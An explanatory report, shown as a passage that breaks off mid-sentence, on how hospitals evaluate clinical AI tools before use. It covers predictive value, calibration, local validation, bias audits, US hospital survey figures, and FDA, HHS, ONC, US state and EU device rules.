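# Evaluating clinical AI before deployment: ethics review, local validation, bias audits and the rules that require them

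## Clinical AI and the reviews that can come before its use

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses machine learning or other statistical models to inform decisions about a patient's care. Hospitals use it to rank waiting patients by urgency, identify inpatients whose condition may worsen and find signs of disease in scans. It is now common in the United States. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimated from a national survey that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025, a figure that also includes software for writing notes, billing and scheduling.

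A regulator, an ethics committee or the hospital itself may review a clinical AI tool before it is used with patients. They look at different things, and a tool can satisfy one without being reviewed by the others, so saying that a tool has "passed review" means little unless it is clear who reviewed it.

### The kinds of tool

A triage tool ranks patients by urgency or directs them to a level of care. A diagnostic tool detects a disease or proposes what illness a patient has. Many products do both. For example, some software detects a possible bleed on a brain scan and then moves that scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, and either step can be wrong.

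Risk-scoring software runs inside the electronic health record, the hospital's central store of patient data. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, age and past diagnoses to compute the probability of an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). When the probability crosses a threshold, the software alerts staff. Richwine and colleagues reported that 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks in 2025. Image-reading software applies a trained model to X-rays, CT scans or photographs and marks suspected findings. About 55% of hospitals had AI that helps to interpret images, and 73% of those got it only from sources other than their health record vendor.

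Patients use symptom checkers earlier, often before meeting any clinician. They answer questions on a phone or website, and the software returns possible causes and advice on where to seek care. Older versions follow fixed question trees or tables of probabilities. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let patients describe their symptoms in their own words and reply in free text. This makes them more flexible but harder to test, because rewording a complaint can change the answer and there may be no score or threshold to inspect. About 32% of hospitals had a patient-facing chatbot in 2025, though the survey did not separate chatbots that give medical advice from those that book appointments.

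### What a tool's error rates mean at one hospital

Take an invented hospital whose emergency department receives 40,000 visits a year. In 2% of them, 800 visits, the patient has the illness that a new tool looks for. The developer (the company or team that makes the tool) reports a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness it leaves unflagged. If both figures hold at this hospital, and each visit counts as one patient, a year looks like this:

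| | Has the illness | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 680 | 3,920 | 4,600 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 35,280 | 35,400 |
| Total | 800 | 39,200 | 40,000 |

Staff receive about 4,600 alerts a year, or nearly 13 a day, and 3,920 of the alerts are false. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the illness, is 680 divided by 4,600, or about 15%. In general, with *p* for the proportion of patients who are ill,

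PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

The proportion *p* depends on the hospital's patients, not on the tool. Where 10% of patients are ill, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 3,400 true alerts and 3,600 false ones over 40,000 visits, a PPV of about 49%. A developer who tested the tool there could truthfully report that nearly half of its alerts were right, but a doctor at the invented hospital would find that only about one in seven were.

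Accuracy, the share of patients the tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide when an illness is rare. Here it is 89.9%. A tool that flagged no one would be 98% accurate but miss all 800 ill patients.

Developers also often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the illness scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every patient with the illness scores higher than every patient without it. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot be used to determine how many alerts a given threshold will produce or whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. For example, halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged.

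Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, covers that last point. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated tool assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten has the illness. Suppose the developer built the tool where 10% of patients had the illness, and its predictions still average 10% at the invented hospital. It would then predict 4,000 cases a year when only 800 occur. The tool may still rank patients by risk very well, but a doctor who takes its percentages at face value will overestimate the risk about fivefold on average.

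The table's figures hold only if sensitivity and specificity are the same elsewhere as at the developer's test sites, and they may not be. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 empirical studies and reports, lists several things that can alter a tool's performance outside the setting where it was developed: the mix of patients, the way data are recorded, local information systems, working routines and clinicians' behaviour. This is why a tool needs local validation, which means measuring its performance on the patients and data of the place where it will be used. A bias audit goes further and tests whether errors or benefits fall unequally on groups of patients, and why. A tool with an overall sensitivity of 85% can have a much lower sensitivity among, say, patients over 80.

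### Four reviews that people confuse

None of the four reviews below has to include local validation by its nature, although any of them may draw on it.

| Review | Who carries it out | What sets it off | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market authorisation | A medical device regulator, or a body it designates | A developer wants to sell software that the law treats as a medical device | Whether the developer may market the product for a stated purpose |
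| Ethics approval | An ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB) | Someone plans research on people or on data that identify them | Whether the study may go ahead, and on what terms |
| Governance review | The deploying organisation: the hospital, clinic or health service that puts the tool into use | The organisation's own policy | Whether its staff may use the tool, and how |
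| Impact assessment | Usually the deploying organisation | A statute, such as a data protection law | What risks to privacy or other rights the use creates, and how to reduce them |

Market authorisation covers a product and its intended purpose. The evidence comes from the developer, and generally from other hospitals' patients. Even if a regulator were right to accept the figures of 85% and 90%, the invented hospital would still face 3,920 false alerts, because no regulator has examined its proportion of ill patients, its threshold or its staffing. Some software falls outside the legal definition of a device, so the regulator never reviews it.

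Ethics approval depends on whether an activity counts as research. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how thousands of hospitals use such tools, needed no IRB oversight because its data described organisations, not people. A hospital that tests a tool in a formal study will usually have to put its plan before a committee, but one that buys the tool for routine care may not, even if it has tested nothing, because it is not doing research. A committee's approval of a study does not certify that the tool works or cover routine use afterwards.

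Of the four reviews, only the governance review naturally focuses on a particular tool in a particular hospital, and it also varies the most. In an interview for Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), the health policy researcher Paige Nong described talks with 13 American academic medical centres. Their processes ranged from a standing committee that reviewed every tool involving machine learning to a single person who made the decision. Only four of the 13 described any consideration of equity. These large teaching institutions probably have more staff for such reviews than most hospitals do.

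Having a review process does not ensure that every tool goes through it. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least sometimes. Imprivata, which ran the survey, sells security products and gains from alarm about unapproved tools, and "at least sometimes" may cover a single lapse with a minor office tool. IT approval is also narrower than governance review, because an IT department can establish that a triage tool is secure without learning whether it ranks patients correctly.

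An impact assessment is a document that an organisation is legally required to write about its own plans. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, an organisation must carry one out before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment can expose problems, such as a supplier that keeps patient data for its own purposes. But a hospital might complete a privacy assessment without measuring the tool's sensitivity.

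"No prior ethics review" means here that no ethics committee examined this use of the tool before its first use in patients' care. The claim can be true even if the use was lawful, the product was authorised and people at the hospital thought about fairness or consent. Anyone judging such a claim should ask for four separate documents: the authorisation with its stated purpose, the ethics committee's decision, the record of the governance decision and the impact assessment. A letter from an ethics office stating that a project is not research belongs with the ethics committee's decision, but it is not a favourable review, because it records only that the committee did not need to review the project.

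### How often hospitals test their tools

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly questionnaire on information technology, which has covered predictive AI since 2023. Predictive AI here means models that classify patients or give them a risk score. The chief information officer usually fills in the questionnaire. About half of hospitals responded in 2024, and analysts weight the answers to account for those that did not. Hospitals report whether all, most, some, few or none of their models have been evaluated for accuracy and for bias on data from the hospital or its wider health system.

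In 2024, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 74% had done so for bias. Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models, with 71% doing so for accuracy and 57% for bias. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises a *Health Affairs* study in which Nong and colleagues found much lower rates for 2023, with 61% of hospitals evaluating their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

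The two sets of figures differ mainly in the rule of counting. The wording that Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) quotes from Nong's paper is that fewer than half of hospitals "systematically evaluated models for bias", which fits a count of hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Other analyses of the same surveys point the same way:

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
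|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated at least a few models | 80% | 82% | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluated all or most models | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Nong and colleagues | 61% | – | 44% | – |
| Huang and colleagues, all or most models | 62.6% | 70.7% | 45% | 56.9% |

Nong's 44% for 2023 cannot be compared directly with the 74% for 2024, because the two figures use different rules for counting bias testing. On the stricter rule the rate rose by 13 percentage points, and on the looser rule by one point. Apparently, few hospitals began testing, and those that already tested some of their models began testing more of them. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower rates for 2024, 65.6% for accuracy and 52.9% for bias, probably because it also counts hospitals whose models run outside the health record. It includes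 monitoring after deployment as a third check, and reports that 32.6% of hospitals did none of the three for most of their models.

The headline percentages also don't show how many hospitals answered "don't know." In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias. These hospitals seem to be included in the total, since the 82% that reported an accuracy evaluation and the 15% that did not know add up to 97%. If so, only about 3% said outright that they had evaluated no model for accuracy, and most of the 18% that did not report an evaluation did not know. The difference matters little to a patient. Huang and colleagues also found that 16.8% of hospitals were unsure in 2024 who had developed their models, up from 1% in 2023, which makes it hard for those hospitals to ask for the developer's evidence.

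A more basic limit is that the survey records whether someone has evaluated the models, but not whether they did so before first use. A hospital that switched on a sepsis score in January and first checked it in September counts as having evaluated it. So does one that relied on a test at a larger sister hospital, or that calculated the score's AUROC but not its PPV. The percentages are therefore best read as an upper limit on how many hospitals validate most of their tools locally before use.

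They also mix clinical models with models for billing and scheduling. According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals that predicted inpatients' risks were more likely to report local testing than those that used models for billing or for following up outpatients, so the rate of local testing for bedside tools may be somewhat higher than the average. Nong told Tradeoffs that she did not see her findings as a sign of major clinical risks, because hospitals have quality-improvement and legal staff who oversee clinical care. She worried more about scheduling and billing. Her reasoning applies best to errors that staff can see. At the invented hospital, the tool gives no alert for the 120 ill patients it misses, and their delayed treatment will look like any other delay unless somebody checks for missed cases.

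These evaluation figures do not cover language models. By 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but Richwine and colleagues analysed questions about its adoption, origin and purpose, not its testing. Earlier findings are not encouraging. Everson and colleagues found that, among hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models in 2024, 28.2% already had a language model connected to the health record.

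Hospitals' money and size account for much of the variation. In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a multi-hospital system had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The figures for bias were 62% and 31%. The gaps grew from 22 points for accuracy and 16 for bias in 2023 to 35 and 31 in 2024, because rates rose at system hospitals and stayed about the same at independent ones. Rural hospitals trailed urban ones by 15 points on accuracy and 11 on bias.

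Expertise seems to help explain why some hospitals are more likely than others to test their models locally. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in Nong's 2023 data, hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally, which the researchers attributed to the similar skills that building and testing require. Hospitals that took models from their record supplier tested less often. These are associations in survey answers, and wealthier hospitals differ from poorer ones in many other ways. The explanation is still plausible, because someone has to extract the records, establish which patients were actually ill and compare the results with the tool's output.

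Even large organisations often lack the means to test AI tools themselves. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that more than 90% of the health systems in a 2026 poll had deployed AI from outside suppliers, while 44% had a dedicated data platform or environment for testing. UPMC Enterprises (2026), which publicised the poll, has an interest in the result because it is the commercial arm of a Pittsburgh health system that has built such a platform. Nong told Tradeoffs that a lack of resources leaves small hospitals with two bad choices: using tools they cannot validate, or avoiding AI and forgoing any good it might have done their patients.

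## What United States law requires before first use

No general federal rule requires an American hospital to test an AI tool on its own patients before using it. Most federal duties fall on developers. The hospital's main federal duty is to look for discrimination in the tools that support its clinical decisions. State laws mostly add duties to tell patients about AI or to keep a clinician responsible for its output. The duties that apply depend on whether the tool is a medical device, whether the hospital takes federal money, whether the tool came as part of a certified health record system, and which state the hospital is in.

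### Whether the tool is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its developer intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress narrowed that definition in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) traces the change to the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempted some clinical decision support software. The law firm Covington sets out the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

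1. Its developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
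4. It enables that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA published guidance interpreting these criteria in 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026. The guidance does not bind the courts, but developers follow it because it indicates when the agency is likely to act.

The largest change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA considered software a device if it gave one specific diagnosis or a risk score for a specific disease, because it treated such output as more than a recommendation. The FDA now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning that it will not act against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*,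 point out that the FDA's new examples include several risk scores. One predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would need FDA review if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic data with no established relevance.

Software under enforcement discretion is still legally subject to FDA device requirements, and the FDA can change its policy without new legislation. More importantly for a buyer, the FDA has not examined the evidence. A hospital that asks for the authorisation will find none, although the developer has broken no rule that the FDA intends to enforce. Gonzalez and Newberger, who welcome parts of the revision, warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. The hospital's local validation may be the first independent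 check of such a tool.

The new guidance changes little for software that analyses medical images, because analysing an image rules out the exemption. A tool that detects a possible bleed on a brain scan and moves the scan up the queue is therefore a device. The FDA did make an allowance for software that proposes a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings.

Software that uses vital signs may or may not qualify for the exemption, depending on how often the signs are measured. According to the FDA, separate readings taken at a visit do not generally amount to a "pattern", but continuous or nearly continuous monitoring does. A score based on one blood pressure reading at triage might therefore qualify, while a score based on a bedside monitor would not.

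Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA has widened the exemption for software that issues urgent alerts. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) argues that it did so when it stopped discussing time-critical decisions and automation under the criterion on recommendations. But Covington found that the FDA had moved this discussion to the criterion on independent review, as did Gonzalez and Newberger. Under that criterion, the concern is that a clinician who must act at once may have no time to check why the software raised an alert. Such a clinician is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. The second reading is more convincing, because software that fails any one criterion loses the exemption. The FDA still has not defined "time-critical", so its example of a 24-hour prediction is the most useful guide available.

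Suppose the invented hospital's tool uses age, routine vital signs and laboratory results, and staff are meant to act on its alerts within minutes. That urgency probably makes it a device, even though it does not analyse images or continuous signals, so the developer should have FDA authorisation. If the developer instead offered the same model, with the same 85% sensitivity, for choosing which patients to invite to a clinic over the coming year, the FDA might not require authorisation. A buyer should therefore compare the developer's statement of intended use with what the hospital plans to do, because a score sold for planning clinics may not have been reviewed for use as an emergency alert.

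It is less clear how the criteria apply to machine learning. Covington notes that the FDA presented the revision as an AI measure, yet the guidance does not address AI directly. The FDA expects recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed literature. The agency has not explained how a proprietary model that learned patterns from hospital records could meet that expectation.

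Patient-facing triage software cannot qualify for the exemption, which covers only software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. Under those policies, the FDA leaves some symptom checkers alone and regulates other decision support for patients as devices. Covington lists the boundary between the two as an open question and suggests that the FDA might address it when revising its policy on mobile medical applications, which the agency planned to do in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (confirm). A hospital that wants to put a triage chatbot on its website should ask the developer in writing which policy it relies on.

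### How a device reaches the market

A developer usually needs the FDA's permission to sell software that is a medical device and is not under enforcement discretion. There are three main routes to getting that permission.

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the device statute. The developer must show that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to a device legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the developer must also show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. For image-reading software, developers often provide this evidence by testing the product on stored scans labelled by experts and calculating its sensitivity and specificity. The FDA can ask for a clinical study, but not every 510(k) needs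 one.

The De Novo route is for devices with low to moderate risk and no predicate. The developer must show that the general rules for all devices, together with any special controls the FDA writes for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The special controls can include particular performance tests. In February 2018 the FDA used this route to authorise Viz.ai's ContaCT, which looks for signs of a stroke on CT scans and alerts a specialist. The company compared the software with neuroradiologists on 300 stored scans. Once the FDA had created that category, other developers could use the 510(k) route for similar triage products.

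Premarket approval, the most demanding route, applies to the highest-risk devices. The developer must provide valid scientific evidence, normally including clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective. Showing that it is equivalent to an older product is not enough. Few AI triage or diagnostic tools go through premarket approval.

None of these routes requires a test at the buyer's site. The FDA reviews a product and its labelled use before the developer sells it, often before anyone knows which hospitals will buy it. It uses results from patients at the test sites to judge how the product will work for all later patients, and the studies behind cleared tools vary in quality. The FDA regulates the companies that make and sell devices, and federal law limits its power to interfere with how practitioners use legally marketed devices on their patients.

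Device law gives the hospital some duties, such as reporting deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but most of these duties begin after first use. The law may also cover software that a hospital writes for itself, because the definition of a device depends on intended use, not on whether anyone sells the product. When the FDA approves a device, it can also approve a plan for future changes, which allows the developer to make those changes without a new application. The hospital should therefore record which version it tested and require notice of any change.

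The FDA also withdrew a document that buyers could have used as a checklist. Sheppard Mullin reports that on 7 January 2026, a day after issuing the new decision support guidance, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device. That guidance, which regulators from several countries had drafted together, divided the evidence into three parts:

- a valid clinical association, meaning that the software's output corresponds to the illness or condition in question;
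- analytical validation, meaning that the software correctly turns its input data into that output;
- clinical validation, meaning that the output serves its intended purpose in the intended patients.

The withdrawal did not change the statutory standards for authorisation. A developer must still support its claims, and a hospital can still ask for evidence under each heading. But if a developer objects, the hospital can no longer cite the list as current FDA guidance.

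### The duty to look for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal financial assistance. Nearly all hospitals receive this assistance through Medicare or Medicaid. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The relevant section, 45 CFR 92.210, covers all tools that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, automated or not, including paper flowcharts and neural networks, whether or not the FDA regulates them.

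The section prohibits hospitals from discriminating through their use of such tools. Since 1 May 2025 it has also required them to make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

Many risk scores use age or sex, so a hospital's list is likely to be long. The hypothetical hospital's tool uses age, so it belongs on the list. To meet its duty to mitigate, the hospital might check whether the tool misses more cases among older patients and, if so, change the threshold or have a nurse review patients over 80 whom the tool did not flag. The hospital does not have to remove age from the model, and doing so could make the predictions worse.

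A hospital that checks an algorithm's inputs only for race can miss serious bias. In a public letter to HHS, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The general prohibition still covers discrimination that arises this way, but detecting it requires a bias audit.

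HHS did not define "reasonable efforts" in the regulation, but said when it issued the rule that its Office for Civil Rights would consider a hospital's size and resources, and whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or had customised it. The office would also consider whether the developer had supplied information about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. A large teaching hospital would therefore have to do more than a small rural clinic. Neither is explicitly required to carry out a statistical bias audit or to finish its checks before first use, but waiting is risky because the prohibition on discrimination applies from the first patient.

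Section 92.210 remains in force after a court ruling against other parts of the 2024 rule. On 22 October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down several provisions to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published on 2 June, lists those provisions, which do not include 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. The ruling probably narrows 92.210 in one respect, because HHS can no longer enforce the provision that included gender identity in the rule's description of sex discrimination. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk are otherwise unchanged.

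### The disclosure rule that ends on 28 December 2026

To meet these duties, a hospital needs to know what is inside a tool, and there has been a federal rule to help it find out for software in the health record. HHS's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had a certified record, according to survey data cited in the proposal for the latest changes (Federal Register, 2025).

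ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, added requirements for predictive tools. Developers could use either the old or the new decision support criterion until the end of that year, after which only the new one counted towards the basic definition of a certified record (ONC, 2024). ONC's guide to the new criterion, *Decision support interventions* (2024), shows that it also covered ordinary functions, such as allowing designated users to configure alerts. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that a tool counted as predictive if it derived relationships from training data and used them to produce an output such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. The level of risk did not matter, so a score that the FDA did not regulate could still fall under the disclosure rule.

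For each predictive tool that it supplied, the record developer had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises what they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use, intended patients, and known risks and limits;
- the data used to train it;
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed;
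- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

The list also covered the use of race, sex, age and similar characteristics as inputs, which a hospital needs to know about to comply with 92.210. The developer also had to apply risk management to these tools.

The rule required disclosure but not testing. For some attributes, including external validation, a developer could state that no information was available. The developer of a hospital's health record software had to provide a place to record the information, but did not have to fill it in for tools the hospital had built or bought elsewhere. This left out many AI tools that read medical images, since Richwine and colleagues found that most hospitals with imaging AI get it only from other suppliers.

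ONC is now removing these requirements. Its HTI-5 proposal of December 2025 would have abolished 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, abolishes 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule still removes the source attributes, the risk management requirement, and the developer's duty to keep both up to date.

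The disclosure requirement formally applies until 28 December 2026, when its removal takes effect. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, gives that date for everything except three technical instructions, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The proposal had tied the decision support change to the rule's main effective date, and *Nonalgorithmic* also gives 28 December for the removal. In the remaining weeks, a hospital can save the source attributes for every predictive tool in its record, since developers will be free to remove them afterwards.

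ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), says the changes will reduce burdens on developers and promote innovation. In its proposal, ONC had argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the model card attributes, and that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" opening or editing one. It added that the expected benefits had not appeared, that other technology companies working in healthcare did not face the same requirement, and that removing it would encourage innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also said in the final rule that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. HHS estimates that HTI-5 as a whole, including the end of model cards, will save $1.55 billion.

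Nonalgorithmic reports that most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some said that the people who needed the information were those who choose, buy and oversee a hospital's tools, and that bedside clinicians were never its main readers. The California Department of Justice made a similar case, drawing on an inquiry it began in 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally could not see how vendors had built their models. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this affected bias. The department argued that if the cards were hard to use, ONC should improve them.

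The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The survey is weak evidence that hospitals used the federal model cards, because people who join such a coalition are likely to value transparency and may never have opened a card. The inquiry is more persuasive because it describes hospitals that lacked the information they needed, but it began before the disclosure rule existed, so it cannot show that the rule solved the problem. Neither side seems to have measured whether hospitals with access to the attributes chose better tools.

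ONC's case is weakest where it relies on other regulators. Many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's review, and the January guidance increased the number of risk scores that the agency does not review. The nondiscrimination rule does cover those tools, but it makes the hospital do the work. From 28 December, the hospital can no longer rely on the federal disclosure rule to get the developer's information. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, with an updated set for every new version of the model. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

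### State laws in California, Texas and Colorado

State laws on clinical AI are recent and change often, so a hospital should check the points marked "confirm" against the current statute.

California's AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. They must tell patients that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human. These requirements do not apply to messages that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed, or to administrative matters such as appointments and bills. A hospital chatbot that tells a patient with chest pain where to seek care would normally need the notice, which must stay on display throughout the conversation. Since 1 January 2026, a second California law, AB 489, has barred developers and deploying organisations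 from presenting an AI system in ways that suggest a licensed professional is giving the advice.

Neither law requires anyone to check whether the advice is right. California's general civil rights and consumer laws still apply to AI, and the state's Department of Justice has warned that algorithmic discrimination in healthcare may violate them.

Texas regulates the use of AI in diagnosis more directly. Since 1 September 2025, SB 1188 has allowed practitioners to use AI to help with diagnosis or to recommend treatment from a patient's record only while acting within the scope of their licence. They must review the records that the AI creates and tell patients about its use. HB 149, a broader law that took effect on 1 January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a health service or treatment no later than the day they first provide the care, or as soon as reasonably possible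 in an emergency.

If the invented hospital were in Texas, it would need to set up a way of telling emergency patients about its tool before switching it on. It would have to notify everyone whose care involves the tool, including patients the tool does not flag, because the absence of an alert can also influence a doctor.

HB 149 also prohibits using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself prove intent. A Texas hospital could therefore comply with this part of state law and still have to reduce a risk of discrimination under the federal rule. Texas can also act against developers. The California Department of Justice notes that the Texas attorney general settled with a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products.

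Colorado's position is the least settled. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have come closest to requiring the deploying organisation to carry out an assessment. Organisations using "high-risk" AI in decisions about healthcare, among other services, would have had to manage the risk of discrimination, complete impact assessments and notify the people affected. The act exempted some systems authorised by federal agencies and some healthcare recommendations that take effect only if a clinician acts on them. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower act, SB 26-189, which concentrates on notice and explanation and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (confirm). If that date holds, neither act binds a hospital in December 2026, but a hospital planning to introduce a tool in the new year should read the replacement first.

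### Duties by type of tool

More than one row of the table can apply to the same tool. The federal nondiscrimination duty applies to every clinical tool in the table if the hospital receives federal funds.

| Tool | Duty | Duty-holder |
|---|---|---|
| Image reader | Obtain FDA authorisation, usually through a 510(k) | Developer |
| Urgent alert, such as a warning of sepsis | Obtain FDA authorisation, on the FDA's current reading of the exemption | Developer |
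| Less urgent risk score for clinicians | No FDA review if it meets all four criteria or falls under enforcement discretion | Developer must establish which applies |
| Symptom checker or triage chatbot for patients | Obtain FDA authorisation unless another FDA policy leaves the product alone | Developer |
| Any tool that supports clinical decisions | Avoid discrimination; identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar inputs; make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk (45 CFR 92.210) | Deploying organisation that receives federal funds |
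| Predictive tool supplied with a certified health record | Disclose 31 source attributes and manage risks, until 28 December 2026 | Developer of the certified record |
| Generative AI that gives patients clinical information in California | Say that AI produced the message and how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified professional has reviewed it | Deploying organisation |
| AI that offers health advice in California | Do not suggest that a licensed professional is giving the advice | Developer and deploying organisation |
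| AI used for diagnosis in Texas | Review the records it creates and tell patients about its use | Practitioner |
| AI used in any health service or treatment in Texas | Tell patients by the day care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | Provider of the care |
| AI used in decisions about healthcare in Colorado | Give notice and explanations from 1 January 2027 (confirm) | Mainly the deploying organisation (confirm) |

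## What European, British and other rules require before first use

European and British law, like American law, leaves most testing of a clinical AI tool to its developer, but it requires more of hospitals. In England, hospitals must already write a safety case before they switch on software that could affect patients' care. Hospitals in the European Union (EU) will have duties under the AI Act, including assessing how emergency triage tools affect patients' rights. EU lawmakers have postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

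### How EU device law treats diagnostic software

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021 to products, including software, that their makers intend for medical purposes such as diagnosis, prediction and treatment. It sorts them into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Rule 11 in the regulation's Annex VIII sets the class for software:

| What the software does | Class |
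|---|---|
| Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm to health | III |
| Informs decisions that could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery | IIb |
| Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Monitors other bodily processes | IIa |
| Anything else | I |

A notified body must assess the developer's compliance before a product in class IIa or higher can carry the CE mark and go on sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that national authorities designate for this work. Developers of class I software generally certify it themselves.

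The hypothetical hospital's tool warns of an illness that staff must act on within minutes, so it would probably fall into class IIb or III. Under EU guidance on Rule 11, the class also depends on how much the software contributes to the decision. A tool that makes the diagnosis itself ranks higher than one that helps a doctor choose the next test.

Article 61 of the MDR requires a clinical evaluation for every device. The developer must plan it, gather clinical data, assess them critically and justify the amount of evidence. EU guidance for software recommends evidence of a valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance. A European buyer can still cite these three headings, which are much the same as those in the document that the FDA withdrew in January 2026. The data may come from stored records, although class III devices normally need a clinical investigation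 (a study on patients). A notified body's review, like the FDA's, does not cover the buyer's own patients.

Some products on sale have never had this review. Transitional periods for older devices run until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class and certain conditions, according to the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the device rules. The previous law put much diagnostic software in class I, so a CE mark on an older tool may rest on the developer's own declaration, and a buyer should ask which law the certificate was issued under.

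### Tools a hospital builds for itself

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a hospital make and use its own device without a CE mark or a notified body. The hospital must meet these conditions:

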